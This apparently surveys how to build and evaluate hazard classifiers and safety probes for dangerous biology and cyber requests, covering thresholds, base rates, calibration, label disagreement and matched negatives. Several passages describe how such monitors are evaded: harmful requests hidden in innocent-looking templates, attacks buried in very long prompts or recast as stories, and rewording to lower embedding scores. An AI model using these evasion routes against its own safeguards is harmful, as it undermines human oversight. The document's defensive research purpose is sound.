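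The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. Executability and net-new risk had a description for each level, while overall harm had only labels such as "minor harm" and "moderate harm". Clearer descriptions might have raised agreement on overall harm as well. The combined score also has a built-in advantage if, as the formula implies, all three experts' ratings of a reply were multiplied by the same H. Under either explanation, experts still agree more when they answer narrow, well-defined questions.

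Li and colleagues also automated the ratings. For executability, a language model writes a ten-item checklist of what a workable plan would need and checks the reply against it. If the reply lacks something essential, the rating stays low. For net-new risk, the model extracts up to ten technical claims, searches the web for each, and judges how hard the claims would be to find and to combine. The difficulty of combining them matters because a text can assemble public facts into something that would be hard to work out from the separate sources. A hazard scorer that embeds one passage at a time doesn't search the web, and it can't detect a hazard that appears only when someone reads several passages together.

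In one test, Li and colleagues changed critical values in harmful replies so the procedures would no longer work. Their score fell by 27%, while a language model's overall harm rating barely changed. They didn't test embeddings, but changing a number alters only a few characters, and even negation moves most text embeddings very little. An embedding-based hazard score would probably be almost the same for a working procedure and a broken one.

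### Why expert labels are scarce

Each sample in the *SciHazard* study took an average of 1.47 hours to label and another 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of review. That is about 470 hours for 173 samples, or considerably more if the average covers only one of the three experts. At 2.7 hours each, labelling the 26,000 prompts that Ahmed and colleagues used to train their filter would take about 70,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. Yes-or-no labels would be much faster to produce, but they would be closer to the overall ratings that experts disagreed about.

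The work took so long partly because the experts had to check the science. They searched papers, patents and the web to separate harmful information that would work from invented or mistaken claims. Someone without training in the field would find this difficult, so a developer can't simply hire more people, as it could to label spam.

Labelled data can also be more dangerous than the text it came from. The experts had to turn the harmful content of each reply into an action guide of at least 200 words, then note what would stop it from working. A collection of such guides would be valuable to an attacker, because the experts would already have removed the errors and pointed out the remaining obstacles.

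Research teams handle this risk differently. Li and colleagues released their questions publicly. Quan and colleagues review each request for their prompts and trained classifier, and recipients must agree not to share the prompts. Restricting access makes misuse harder, but fewer outsiders can then check whether the labels are right.

### How disagreement limits a test

Experts in other fields also disagree. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators rated 430 items on the dual-use risks of cyber knowledge. Pairs of annotators chose the same level 52.5% of the time and were within one level of each other 87% of the time. Alpha was 0.615, close to the figure for overall harm in *SciHazard*. A classifier that matched one annotator's exact level 60% of the time would agree with that annotator more often than another annotator typically does, so the 40% of cases where it differed wouldn't be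 clear evidence of a fault.

Agreement depends heavily on how many borderline cases a dataset contains. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five language models to classify prompts as requests for working malicious code or only for knowledge. The models' agreement, on another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.94 for one source of prompts but 0.78 for the source with the most borderline cases. Developers often leave contested examples out of a test, as McKenzie and colleagues did, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

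When hazardous passages are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can distort the results. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are truly hazardous, and annotators miss 10% of those and wrongly label 1% of the harmless passages as hazardous. They would label 189 passages hazardous, 90 correctly and 99 wrongly.

A perfect scorer would flag exactly the 100 hazardous passages. Against these labels, it would have a recall of 48% (90 out of 189) and a precision of 90%. The developers would wrongly conclude that it misses about half the hazards, and they might train it to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

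If three annotators with the same error rates labelled every passage and the majority decided, the perfect scorer's measured recall would rise to about 97%. But this triples the cost of labelling, and it works only if the annotators make their mistakes independently. If all three follow a rule that overrates the hazard of certain viruses, they will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote won't correct them.

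A poor scorer can also look excellent when the training and test labels contain the same mistakes. If the annotators label every passage about a listed virus as hazardous, a scorer that detects only the topic will agree with them almost perfectly. The same can happen when one language model labels both sets, since high test accuracy then shows mainly that the scorer reproduces the model's labels. To find such errors, a developer needs a separate test set in which experts have judged hazardous and harmless passages on the same subject. This set can be much smaller than the training set, so it is the best use of limited expert time.

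## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how rare hazardous passages are in the text being scored and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A benchmark measures neither, so a threshold that did well on one may be useless on real text.

### A million passages

Suppose a scorer with 90% recall goes through 1,000,000 passages, of which 100 are hazardous. Both the recall and the base rate are illustrative assumptions. The scorer flags 90 of the hazardous passages. At the 5.4% false positive rate that Ahmed and colleagues report for logistic regression, it also flags about 53,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 90 out of 54,085, or 0.17%, and a reviewer would have to read about 600 flagged passages for each hazard found.

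In general, if π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this formula to stricter thresholds.

| False positive rate | Harmless passages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 53,995 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

At two minutes per passage, checking every flag would take about 1,800 hours (roughly a year of full-time work) in the first row and 36 hours in the third.

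The table makes strict thresholds look better than they are, because it holds recall at 90% when raising the threshold also lowers recall. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, fine-tuned a language model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text for a chatbot to process. The model caught 94.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% but only 65.3% at 0.1%. With recall of 65.3%, the precision in the third row would be 6.1%, and the classifier would miss about a third of the hazards.

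The same detector's precision varies with the proportion of hazardous passages in the text it scores. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that one prompt-injection detector has a precision of 89.3% when one prompt in ten is an attack and 7.0% when one in 1,000 is. Both figures are consistent with a recall about 75 times the false positive rate, which would be a good result on most benchmarks.

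Long documents need even stricter thresholds. If one flagged passage is enough to flag a document, a false positive rate of p per passage becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N for a document of N passages. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 short windows, where a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.0025%. The formula assumes independent errors, but windows from one document tend to resemble one another, so the true rate is probably lower than 98%, though still far above 1%.

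### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a passage is hazardous, given its score. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the passage costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the passage is harmless. Letting it through costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is cheaper when

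(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the scorer should flag any passage with more than a 0.1% chance of being hazardous. A good threshold can therefore have low precision when misses are much worse than false alarms.

C_FN, the loss from a false negative, is harder to estimate than the loss from a false positive. A developer can count complaints and reviewers' hours, but it is very hard to say how much one more hazardous passage in a training set raises the chance of an attack. The rule is still useful because it shows what ratio between the two losses a threshold implies, and people can then debate that ratio.

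### Why a score of 0.9 can mean 0.09%

The cost rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, and they usually aren't. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the passages that score 0.9 are hazardous. A classifier trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless passages is at best calibrated for collections with that same mix.

The correction is easiest to calculate using odds, the probability of hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. In balanced data the odds are 1 before scoring, so the evidence in the embedding has multiplied them by 9. If one passage in 10,000 is hazardous, the odds start at 1/9,999. Multiplying by 9 gives about 0.0009, or a probability of 0.09%.

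If q is the hazardous share of the training data and π the real base rate, then

real odds = score odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [q/(1 − q)]

For logistic regression trained on balanced data, this means lowering the constant b by the natural logarithm of 9,999, about 9.2, which doesn't change the ranking of passages.

The correction assumes that only the proportions differ between the training data and real text. If the harmless training examples were recipes and the real collection is full of harmless virology, the corrected probabilities will still be too high. The developer also needs a rough estimate of the base rate. If one passage in 1,000 were hazardous instead of one in 10,000, a score of 0.9 would mean a 0.9% probability of hazard, ten times as high. Measuring the base rate directly is laborious, because at the lower rate a random sample of 10,000 passages would contain only one hazard on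 average.

By the same arithmetic, with balanced training data and a base rate of one in 10,000, flagging everything above 0.5 makes sense only if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For the default threshold of 0.25 in *Reflex-Guard*, the ratio is about 30,000. That may be reasonable for some hazards, but Ahmed and colleagues chose the threshold from validation results, not by weighing misses against false alarms. Their stated criterion is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because precision depends on the mix of hazardous and harmless text in the validation data, the threshold that maximises F1 does too.

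### Deleting, reviewing and refusing

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens after text is flagged. The table uses invented harm values, with a miss set at 10,000 in every row, and a base rate of one in 10,000. The last column gives each threshold as the equivalent score from a classifier calibrated on balanced data.

| Response to a flag | Cost | Flag when p exceeds | Score on balanced data |
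|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a document from a training set | 1 per false alarm | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| Send the case to a reviewer | 5 per flag, right or wrong | 0.05% | 0.83 |
| Refuse a user's request | 20 per false alarm | 0.2% | 0.95 |

Deleting one harmless document usually does little harm, because a language model can learn the same facts from others, but a filter that deletes many documents may remove those others too. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, filtered CORD-19, a collection of papers related to coronaviruses, with three keyword lists of increasing breadth. The lists removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the records. A model could probably do without the records removed by the narrowest list, but the broadest list would remove most of what it could learn from the collection. Nobody complains about a deleted document, so a developer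 has to look for these errors by checking how much the filter removes from each field.

A wrong refusal harms the user immediately. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes recover from a model's own refusal by rephrasing, whereas a separate filter's block is final because the prompt never reaches the model. Sending the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some biology requests, should harm the user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold.

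Review has a cost even when the flag is correct, so the rule changes. If C_R is the cost of one review and reviewers recognise every hazard, a passage is worth sending to them when p > C_R / C_FN. If they recognise only 80% of hazards, the threshold rises by a quarter. Reviewers' time is also limited. A team that can read 1,000 passages a month might read the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, and the threshold would then change from month to month.

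A system can also combine the responses. With the costs in the table, the expected cost is 20 × (1 − p) for refusal and 5 for review, so refusal has the lower expected cost only when p is above 75%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, p is that high only when the balanced-data score is above 0.99997. Review would nearly always be the better choice, unless it is too slow for a live conversation. A second classifier can replace the reviewer and recheck the flagged cases to raise precision.

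### What AUC hides

AUC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a scorer's performance there can change its AUC by at most 0.001. But when hazards are rare, higher rates may produce too many false positives for the scorer to be practical.

If 1% of harmless passages score above every hazardous passage and the other 99% score below every hazardous passage, the AUC is 0.99, but any threshold with a false positive rate under 1% catches no hazardous passages. That 1% might be safety protocols for dangerous viruses. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which describes a monitor for a surgical robot, makes the same point about its own AUC figures. A few harmless readings with very high scores barely affect the AUC, but they determine the threshold once someone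 limits the false positive rate.

Jacob and colleagues' detector has an AUC of 0.998 but misses a third of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The gap between AUC and detection rate is larger for probes on internal activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The AUC was 0.912 over all the left-out datasets together, but at a false positive rate of 0.4% the probes caught between 11.5% and 45.8% of attacks, depending on the type.

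AUC can also mislead someone choosing between detectors. At that same 0.4% rate, the text classifier PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of the injections hidden in outside material such as emails, while the probes caught 20.5%. Shire and Kim found that their detectors' ranking reversed at low false positive rates, even though the detectors scored nearly perfectly on a related summary measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

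Reporting recall at fixed false positive rates is more informative. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports it at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic. But even 1% is too high for hazards as rare as one passage in 10,000.

### A good threshold on one dataset can be a bad one on another

Fomin also looked for the threshold that gave the highest F1 on each left-out dataset. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Over all the datasets combined, the best threshold was 0.01, with an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5.

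Some of this variation comes from the mix of prompts. BIPIA, one of the datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, is 95% malicious, so flagging every prompt in it would give an F1 of about 0.98. But deepset, the other, is only 37% malicious, so the mix doesn't explain everything. The probes also seem to give some unfamiliar attacks very low scores. None of these thresholds suits a collection where one passage in 10,000 is hazardous, because with so many harmless passages the best F1 would come from a much higher threshold.

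The false positive rate at a fixed threshold varied just as much. At 0.5, the probes wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and 17.4% of emails from Enron. Tsatsos's thresholds also transferred poorly from one benchmark to another.

A threshold may no longer work after a classifier is retrained, even on the same data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one text classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and chose a threshold for each version on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

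Ahmed and colleagues propose different thresholds for different kinds of prompt. At a threshold of 0.25, their best classifier, which uses decision trees on text-encoder embeddings, caught none of 60 attacks that hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking template. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60. They suggest using the lower threshold when a prompt contains signs of such a template, including phrases like "As a researcher". Real researchers also write that, so the lower threshold would apply to the people most likely to ask harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

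They report that the lower threshold caused no false alarms, because none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. This is hard to believe because the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, apparently on the same test set. That precision implies that more than 100 harmless prompts scored above 0.25.

### Setting a limit on false alarms

One way to choose a threshold is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then catch as many hazards as possible within that limit. Meng and Zhang describe this for a filter that guards a language model against dangerous biology requests. They choose the thresholds λ on a held-out validation set to solve

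minimise JSR(λ) subject to FPR(λ) ≤ ε

where JSR is the share of harmful prompts that get through and ε is the largest acceptable false positive rate. The filter can combine keyword matches, approximate spelling matches, searches for genetic sequences and the cosine similarity of text-encoder embeddings, with a cut-off of 0.67. The embedding check is off by default, so the main results say little about embeddings.

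Meng and Zhang don't give the value of ε, and their test set is too small to confirm a strict one. Only 30 of its 60 prompts are harmless, so each false alarm raises the measured false-alarm rate by 3.3 points. Their narrowest keyword list caught 13 of the 30 harmful prompts and flagged one harmless prompt, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. The broadest list caught 22 harmful prompts and flagged 13 harmless ones.

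To limit false alarms from a single hazard score to 0.1%, a developer could score 10,000 harmless validation passages and set the threshold so that only the ten highest-scoring passages are flagged. Because this threshold depends on only about ten passages, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.055% and 0.18%.

The developer must also test the threshold on passages that were not used to set it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests prompt-injection detectors, chooses its 1% threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since anyone running a real system has to choose the threshold in advance.

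This method assumes that future harmless passages will resemble the validation passages. That could stop being true within days of an outbreak, when thousands of people might ask about the same virus for harmless reasons. The limit on false positives also doesn't ensure that the scorer detects hazards, because a scorer that flags nothing would meet it.

### Setting a limit on misses

Hasan starts from misses instead, using a method called conformal risk control. It needs a calibration set of n known hazards that played no part in training the scorer. For any threshold, let m be the number of these hazards that score below it. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

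(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable miss rate. In Hasan's tests, α was 5% and n averaged about 55. With those numbers, m can be at most 1, so the threshold equals the second-lowest score in the calibration set.

This works because, if the next hazard is a random draw from the same source as the other 55, its score is equally likely to take any of the 56 places in the combined ranking. The scorer misses it only if it comes last or second to last, which has a 2/56 chance, or 3.6%. The 5% limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could still produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of hazards.

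Strict limits need many known hazards. Even if the scorer misses none of the n known hazards, the limit α can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 hazards. With about 55, the lowest limit Hasan could certify was 1.77%. The public database that supplied the toxins has roughly 6,000, which Hasan estimates would be enough for the 0.1% limit.

The argument fails if new hazards differ from the calibration hazards. In that case, the limit becomes α + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the test and calibration score distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Hasan tested this by leaving out one biological family of toxins at a time, which raised the limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. In practice, there were no misses among the 5 to 29 toxins tested in each family. But Hasan could only estimate the distance roughly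 and concedes that the true limit might be higher or lower, so the larger figures aren't a strict guarantee either.

Because only hazards enter the calculation, the guarantee doesn't depend on the base rate. Hasan could therefore use one hazard for every two harmless proteins, although hazards make up far less than 1% of real orders. But the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. When Hasan scored proteins only by their sequence similarity to known toxins, keeping misses within the limit meant flagging every harmless protein. Combining that score with embeddings and a panel of language models produced one false alarm across all ten tests, but each test had only 10 to 58 harmless proteins.

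An attacker can also deliberately break the assumption about future hazards. Someone ordering a toxin could reword its description to lower the embedding score, and Hasan leaves such evasion for later work. A limit on false alarms is less vulnerable to such rewording because harmless users have no reason to make their text look dangerous.

### When no threshold is good enough

There may be no threshold that limits both kinds of mistake as much as a developer wants. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained, aiming for an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold met both targets for any detector. Even at the most favourable settings, the detectors flagged between 23% and 28% of those prompts on average.

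## Can the direction be made to follow hazard and not topic?

Moving the threshold can't help when a harmless virology text scores higher than a hazardous text. The direction has to change, and the most direct way to change it is to train on different harmless examples.

### Matched negatives

In the earlier two-number example, the hazardous training examples averaged (0.9, 0.4), where the first number represents topic and the second represents actionable detail. The harmless examples were general web pages that averaged (0.1, 0.1). Suppose the developer replaces the web pages with harmless virology papers that average (0.9, 0.1). These papers are matched negatives, which are harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of the hazardous ones.

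The difference of means is now (0, 0.3), so topic has no weight. The harmless methods section scores 0.03, the average hazardous example 0.12, and the hazardous passage from an unfamiliar field 0.24. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.12 classifies all three correctly.

But this direction measures actionable detail on any topic, so a precise bread recipe at (0, 0.8) also scores 0.24. A mixture of harmless examples works better. If three-quarters of the examples are virology papers and the rest are web pages, the harmless mean is (0.7, 0.1) and the direction is (0.2, 0.3).

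| Passage | Web pages only | Matched negatives only | Three matched to one web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hazardous example | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Hazardous passage from an unfamiliar field | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Harmless methods section in virology | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Detailed bread recipe | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Only the last column has a threshold, such as 0.27, that classifies all four passages correctly. With these invented numbers, such a threshold exists only if the matched share is between about 56% and 83%. Below that range, the methods section scores higher than the hazard from the unfamiliar field, and above it, the recipe scores higher than the average hazardous example. A real scorer can make both mistakes, so it probably needs both kinds of harmless text.

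Matched negatives are much harder to get than general web pages, which are easy to collect and almost all harmless. Someone has to find or write a text that closely resembles a hazardous one, and an expert has to confirm that it is harmless, but experts disagree most about texts near the boundary. Writing the hazardous half of a pair also creates dangerous text that someone has to keep secure.

Carelessly written pairs of dangerous and harmless texts can produce a direction that follows another irrelevant feature instead of topic. If a writer makes a dangerous protocol harmless by deleting its key steps, the harmless version is also shorter, and a direction trained on many such pairs will partly measure length. Replacing the dangerous words keeps the length the same but may produce text that no real author would write.

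Matched examples also contain a weaker signal. In the two-number example, the distance between the class means falls from 0.85 to 0.30. Because the random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, the developer needs about eight times as many examples to locate the direction equally well, assuming the spread within each class stays the same.

### Hard negatives in the Gemini probes

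The best-documented use of both kinds of harmless text is in Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues used both because such requests closely resemble the everyday work of security staff and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

Their "overtriggering" data is unrelated to security and includes ordinary chat and coding requests from Google's users, with personal details removed. Their "hard negatives" are matched negatives, meaning harmless security requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Security experts selected and labelled the short ones. The longer ones are synthetic conversations that imitate a gradual attack but never become malicious.

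The table shows the error rates of a linear probe and the probe that the team selected for further experiments. The selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, so it does not use a single direction. It then keeps the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

| Test data | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% |
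| Harmless security requests | Wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks altered with known evasion tricks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% |
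| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% |

Even after training with hard negatives, the selected probe flagged harmless security requests about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 149 harmless security requests and 61 harmless conversations. If the sets were that small, the true flag rate for harmless security requests could be from about 3% to 12%, and the numbers of conversations the two probes flagged differ by two.

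Kramár and colleagues don't compare probes trained with and without the hard negatives, so it's unclear how much these examples helped. Their plan lists hard negatives among the training data, but they don't count them separately when they break down the 3,175 training examples into 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 overtriggering examples and 41 attacks spread over conversations.

The team also treated a false alarm on a security question as a fairly minor error. Its overall measure is a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on overtriggering data, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The team set each threshold on validation data that, according to the plan, contained no hard negatives.

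The team first gave misses a weight of 1. The probe selected with that weight flagged 2% of the harmless security requests but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of those rewritten as stories, so the team raised the weight to 5. The training had not separated attacks from harmless security work well enough to avoid a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

The worst failures came from kinds of input that the training data didn't include. The very long prompts surround a request with up to about a million tokens of code. The linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a short attack barely changes the result, and the probe missed nearly every attack in these prompts. Its low false positive rate on long prompts means little, because it flagged almost nothing there.

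Taking maximums can cause the opposite failure. One probe adds up the highest token score from each of twenty learned scoring rules. On long prompts, it caught every attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts, presumably because a million tokens give each rule a million chances to produce a high score.

Training on long prompts also helped. A probe that uses learned weights to average over tokens missed 88% of the long attacks when its training data contained only short prompts. Adding long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.3%, with false positives at 1.2%, but training took 22 times the resources. This is good evidence that the right training data can fix a weakness the developer already knows about.

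The linear probe's results may understate how well it can perform. On twelve public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probes had a median AUC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.94. The team attributes the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Better settings might reduce the linear probe's errors on short prompts, but averaging over a million tokens would still hide a short attack.

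### Removing topic by projection

A developer without matched negatives can try to remove topic from the embeddings. This requires texts labelled by subject, which are far easier to find than texts labelled by hazard. Let U be a matrix whose columns are topic directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new embedding is

x′ = x − UUᵀx

Here Uᵀx gives how far the embedding x extends along each topic direction. Multiplying by U turns those distances back into a vector, and subtracting that vector from x leaves a new embedding that scores zero on every topic direction.

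If the only topic direction is (1, 0), removing it moves the average hazardous example from (0.9, 0.4) to (0, 0.4). The difference of means between hazardous examples and web pages changes from (0.8, 0.3) to (0, 0.3), which is the direction that matched negatives gave. This direction also gives the bread recipe the same high score.

Researchers call this kind of method linear concept erasure. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) defines its goal as changing the embeddings so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats the task as a game between a projection that hides the concept and a linear classifier trained to recover it. In its experiments, removing one direction was enough to reduce the gender information a linear classifier could use.

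A nonlinear classifier might still recover the concept. That is a serious weakness when the aim is to hide a person's gender, but it matters much less for a hazard score that is a dot product.

The greater danger is that the projection removes hazard along with topic. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a simple method, mean projection, which removes the difference between the mean embeddings of texts with and without the concept. This guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept. But if every virology text in the sample is hazardous and every other text is harmless, the topic and hazard directions are the same, so no linear classifier can recover hazard either.

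A partial correlation can also do a lot of damage. Suppose the virology texts average (0.5, 0.4) and the other texts average (0.1, 0.1), because many of the virology texts are laboratory protocols. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), so the topic direction is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the hazard direction (0.8, 0.3) leaves

(0.8, 0.3) − 0.82 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.144, −0.192)

where 0.82 is the dot product of the two directions. The weight on actionable detail is now negative. The harmless methods section scores 0.11, the average hazardous example 0.05, and the hazardous passage from an unfamiliar field −0.11, so the order is completely wrong.

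The example exaggerates the problem because it uses only two numbers, so removing one direction leaves only one other. In general, removing the topic direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of the gap between hazardous texts and matched harmless ones, where c is the cosine between the topic direction and that gap. That is 80% when c is 0.6, as in the example, and 44% when c is 0.9.

The embeddings in the example kept most of the information about hazard. The scores were reversed because the hazard direction was trained with web pages as negatives. With matched negatives, the projected direction would be (−0.144, 0.192), which at least ranks hazardous virology above harmless virology. Projection is therefore not a reliable substitute for matched negatives.

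Some methods try to protect other information while they remove a concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does this for image embeddings. If e is the original embedding, c₁ is the direction of the unwanted concept and c₂, c₃ and so on are the directions to protect, it finds the embedding r closest to e that satisfies

c₁ · r = 0, and cⱼ · r = cⱼ · e for every protected direction

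For a hazard scorer, this approach is circular. The developer would already have to know the hazard direction to protect it, and the second condition leaves every passage's score along that direction unchanged.

Projection also assumes that all the information about a concept lies within a limited set of directions, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) explains. A broad subject such as virology may need many directions, and removing each one could also remove some information about hazard. Projection can't be reversed, so the developer should keep the original embeddings. There seems to be no published test of topic projection on text labelled for hazard.

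### Scoring smaller pieces of text

Topic also enters a hazard direction when one label covers too much text. Suppose a virology paper has nineteen harmless paragraphs at (0.9, 0.1) and one paragraph at (0.9, 0.8) that describes a dangerous method. The whole paper averages (0.9, 0.135). If developers label papers like this one "hazardous" and compare them with web pages at (0.1, 0.1), the difference of means is (0.8, 0.035), which is almost entirely topic.

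If an expert labels each paragraph instead, the nineteen harmless ones become matched negatives, with the same subject and author as the hazardous one. The difference of means within the paper is (0, 0.7). The drawback is that the expert has to make twenty judgements instead of one.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford label individual tokens. They wanted their language models to learn biology but little about medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

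A classifier first labels each token in the training data as medical or not. In one version of the method, medical tokens stay in the language model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder. Document filtering instead discards whole documents.

To compare the approaches, Rathi and Radford varied the classifier's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data, then measured how well each model predicted medical and biological articles. For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering lost less of their ability in biology.

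The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained on filtered data also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

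This is strong evidence that small units can separate closely related subjects. But medicine is itself a subject, so a classifier that detected only topic would be ideal for this task. The experiment doesn't test whether a classifier can separate hazardous virology from harmless virology. The nearest equivalent for hazard would be to remove dangerous methods, keep the rest of virology, and measure how well the model still answers questions about vaccines.

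Hazard may also be harder than topic to locate in single tokens. The name of a drug is medical almost anywhere, but a temperature or a waiting time is hazardous only as part of a particular procedure. A token classifier can use the surrounding text, but someone still has to decide which tokens in a dangerous procedure to label as hazardous. If the danger comes from combining several harmless steps, there may be no good way to choose them.

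### Checks that expose shortcuts

A scorer can still rely on topic after these steps, and its overall AUC may not reveal this. Suppose 90% of the hazardous test passages and 10% of the harmless ones are about virology. A scorer that gives every virology passage a 1 and every other passage a 0 has an AUC of 0.90, counting each tie as half a win. Its AUC among the virology passages is 0.5, because they all get the same score.

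Several fairly cheap checks can expose this and similar shortcuts:

| Possible shortcut | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Calculate the AUC separately within each topic | It falls towards 0.5 |
| Vocabulary | Train a classifier on word counts alone | It does nearly as well as the scorer |
| Length or style | Train a classifier on length, punctuation and capital letters | It does nearly as well as the scorer |
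| Phrasing | Reword harmless passages without changing their meaning | Many of their scores change a lot |
| Features of familiar topics | Leave whole topics out of training, then test on them | The AUC drops sharply |

Vocabulary and phrasing need separate checks. Wang and colleagues found that their probes had learned both "trigger words" and "instructional patterns", the usual structure and wording of harmful prompts. A word-count baseline detects trigger words better than instructional patterns because it ignores most sentence structure.

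If the baseline does well, the test can't show whether the scorer uses the same shortcut, because the shortcut alone is enough to do well. The developer can then repeat the comparison on passages that the baseline gets wrong, such as alarming but harmless ones. If the scorer still does well there, it must be using something besides the shortcut.

If a developer splits passages at random, papers on the same virus will appear in both the training and test data, and a scorer can do well by recognising the virus. Leaving every paper on that virus out of the training data prevents this, but the test then needs both hazardous and harmless papers about it. A drop in AUC may mean that the scorer relied on topic, or that hazards in the new topic differ from those in the training data.

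Protein screening provides a detailed example of such checks, although the embeddings represent amino acid sequences rather than text. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) present software that screens genome-editing plans. They also trained a logistic regression on protein language model embeddings to separate toxins from harmless proteins. The released software doesn't use this classifier and instead compares proteins with prototypes built from 15 toxins and 16 harmless proteins.

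Each group of similar sequences went entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data, much as a developer might hold out whole topics from training. The test set had 482 toxins and 362 harmless proteins. With a false positive rate of 1.1%, the classifier caught 72% of the toxins, compared with 21% for a method based on sequence similarity.

A baseline that used only the proportions of amino acids in each protein, like a word-count baseline for text, did much better than sequence similarity. It caught 56% of the toxins at the same false positive rate. Much of the classifier's success could therefore come from amino acid composition.

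Mahaboob Ali and colleagues then trained a version of the classifier to ignore a protein's composition by penalising it when composition could be inferred from its internal representation. The method resembles concept erasure, and toxin labels are a kind of hazard label, so the experiment gives some indirect evidence about removing topic from text.

The new version had an AUC of 0.985, compared with about 0.93 for composition alone, so the embeddings contain useful information beyond composition. But at the strict threshold it caught only 54% of the toxins, slightly fewer than composition alone. The confidence interval, from 2% to 91%, is too wide to tell which is better at that threshold. The team had specified beforehand that the new version must clearly beat composition there, and reports that it failed.

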